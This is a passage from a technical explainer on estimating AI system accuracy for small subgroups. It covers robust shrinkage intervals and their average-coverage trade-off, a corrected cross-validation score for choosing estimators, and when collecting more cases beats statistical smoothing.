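where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data can't reveal $b$ for one stratum, but they do show roughly how large $b^2$ is on average. Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of biases that would cause the most misses for that average, then choose $\chi$ so that even this distribution gives a miss rate of only 5%. Their recommended version also uses the average of $b^4$, which makes the intervals shorter.

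This guarantees *average coverage*. For any fixed set of true values, at least 95% of the intervals contain their true value on average, if there are many strata. Coverage in a single stratum can be lower. In the earlier example, with 19 strata at 80%, one at 58% and standard errors of 5 points, the simple version of the robust interval extends about 8 points either way, compared with 10 for the direct interval. It covers the true value almost 100% of the time in the 19 strata at 80%, but only about 11% of the time in the badly served one, where it typically runs from 61% to 77%. The average coverage is just over 95%.

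No method can avoid this trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if every stratum's interval must have 95% coverage, no method can make the intervals more than 15% shorter on average than the direct ones. Simultaneous coverage, which requires all the intervals to be right at once, also leaves no room for a substantial improvement. Armstrong and colleagues defend average coverage by arguing that anyone who uses shrinkage has already put the group's results ahead of each individual's. They also show that their intervals tend to fail for the units whose point estimates shrinkage makes worse.

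That defence is reasonable for a table of 200 benchmark topics, but it is weak for an evaluation meant to find the exception. Examining the intervals, as Khodak and colleagues recommend, therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Fogliato and colleagues, who used these robust intervals for language-model benchmarks, warn that evaluators who test hypotheses with them could draw unsupported conclusions. They add that someone interested in only some of the strata shouldn't minimise the average error over all of them.

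If an evaluator includes age band among the variables that set the target, average coverage also holds within each age band, provided that the typical remaining gap doesn't depend on age band or stratum size. Armstrong and colleagues also adapt the method to units chosen because their direct estimates were extreme, which is useful when she reports only the strata that looked worst.

Small samples can also reduce coverage. In simulations with at least 100 units and ten observations in each, average coverage was as low as 92% when the observations were normal and 88% when they were strongly skewed. With only six right-or-wrong scores, it could easily be lower. For a decision about one named group, the better choice is still the direct interval, calculated with a method that suits small samples, such as Wilson's. To be 95% confident about 20 strata at once, the evaluator can apply a simple correction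 that makes each direct interval about 50% wider.

### Checking an estimator without knowing the truth

The experiments on AI data measured each method's error against known true values, which an ordinary evaluator doesn't have. Kawano and colleagues developed a score that estimates this error from the evaluator's own sample. They split each stratum's cases at random into $K$ parts, or folds. For each fold, they fit the candidate estimator to the other folds and compare it with the direct estimate from the fold they left out. The score for stratum $i$ is

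$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(\hat\theta_i^{(-k)}-X_i^{(k)}\big)^2-\hat v_i+2\hat c_i-d_i+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,\hat\theta_i)$$

Here $X_i^{(k)}$ is the direct estimate from fold $k$ alone, and $\hat\theta_i^{(-k)}$ is the candidate's estimate without that fold. The first term is the ordinary cross-validation error, which is too large because the direct estimate from a single fold is very noisy. The term $\hat v_i$ is the variance of $X_i^{(k)}$ across folds, and $\hat c_i$ is the covariance of $X_i^{(k)}$ with the candidate's estimates. Both correct for how the cases happened to fall into folds.

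A second bias remains because all the folds come from the same sample. If that sample is unusually easy, every fold tends to be easy too, and a candidate that follows the direct estimates closely looks better than it is. The last two terms correct for this, where $d_i$ is the variance of the direct estimate from the full sample. With five folds and no correction, the direct estimates would appear to have about a fifth of their actual squared error. The correction has the same form as in Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which SureMap uses for tuning.

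Kawano and colleagues tested the score on the PRISM chatbot ratings with seven candidates, from direct estimates to several versions of smoothing. On one sample of about 108 ratings per stratum, it put all seven in the correct order. It was too optimistic about the winner, reporting an error of 1.09 points when that estimator's typical error over repeated samples was 1.53. They then compared four ways of choosing an estimator, using 100 samples and the same total number of ratings for each:

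| Procedure | Typical error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 1.54 points | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 points | 4.00 |
| Separate test sample, half the ratings | 1.56 points | 2.59 |
| Separate test sample, a fifth of the ratings | 1.68 points | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation chose estimators as well as the corrected version did, but the corrections let the evaluator report a believable error. Without them, she might conclude that usable estimates were too inaccurate to act on.

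With six cases in a stratum, each of the five folds contains only one or two cases, so the variances in the score's formula become very unreliable. The test also combined the strata into one total, weighted by their share of the traffic, so an estimator could get the best total while doing badly in the smallest strata. An evaluator could add up the scores for small strata only, but the result would be noisier. The method also requires a random sample, because in a biased sample the held-out folds have the same bias as the rest.

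Chen offers another check, which needs only the published estimates and their standard errors. The evaluator adds random noise to each estimate to produce two independent versions, then makes her decision with one and scores it with the other. This can test decisions as well as estimates, for example whether the five groups she picked really have low accuracy. The check relies on the estimates being close to normally distributed, so it too is doubtful for strata with six cases.

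### Collecting more cases instead

Shrinkage competes with a simpler option, which is to test the system on more people from the group. A method that cuts a stratum's expected squared error by a fraction $r$ is worth as much, by that measure, as multiplying its number of cases by $1/(1-r)$:

| Method | Cases in the stratum | Cut in expected squared error | Equivalent extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
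| Full use of correct outside margins, in the earlier example of Spanish speakers over 80 | 10 | 24% | 3 |
| Empirical Bayes on language-model benchmarks | 10 | 19% | 2 |
| Empirical Bayes on language-model benchmarks | 50 | 14% | 8 |
| Smoothing, if interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points and the effects of single attributes are known | 6 | 91% | 64 |

The benchmark figures, from Fogliato and colleagues, are averages over strata. The last row looks by far the best, but its gain depends on the assumption that interactions are small. Sixty-four real cases would test that assumption and give a valid interval for the group itself.

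Adding three more cases often costs little. If the strata are question topics with known answers, the evaluator only has to write three questions and run the system on them. Cost becomes a problem when she repeats a large evaluation for every new version. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run one language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. For a deployed chatbot, the conversations already exist, so the main cost is grading. If the company knows which users belong to the small group, it can grade a larger share of their conversations and reweight the results when it calculates overall accuracy.

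In the hospital data, targeted sampling could greatly improve the estimate for a small group. Finding three more Hispanic women over 80 by random sampling would take about 2,500 more patients. But the full pool of admissions should contain about 90 women from this group, and the hospital already knows which of them returned. Using all 90 would reduce the standard error from 16 points to about 4, without outside figures or assumptions about other groups.

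An evaluator needs about 140 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting, with a standard 5% test, that a system's accuracy is 70% rather than 80%. Even 90 cases are too few for that, and a method that adds the equivalent of three cases to a stratum of ten still leaves far too few.

Sometimes the evaluator can't get more cases. A hospital may have treated only six such patients, a new service may have only a few users from the group, or the records may not show who belongs to it. She can still read the six cases, which may reveal a cause that an average would not show. If she needs a number, she has to choose between a direct estimate with a very wide interval and a shrunken one that depends mostly on how the system performs for other people.
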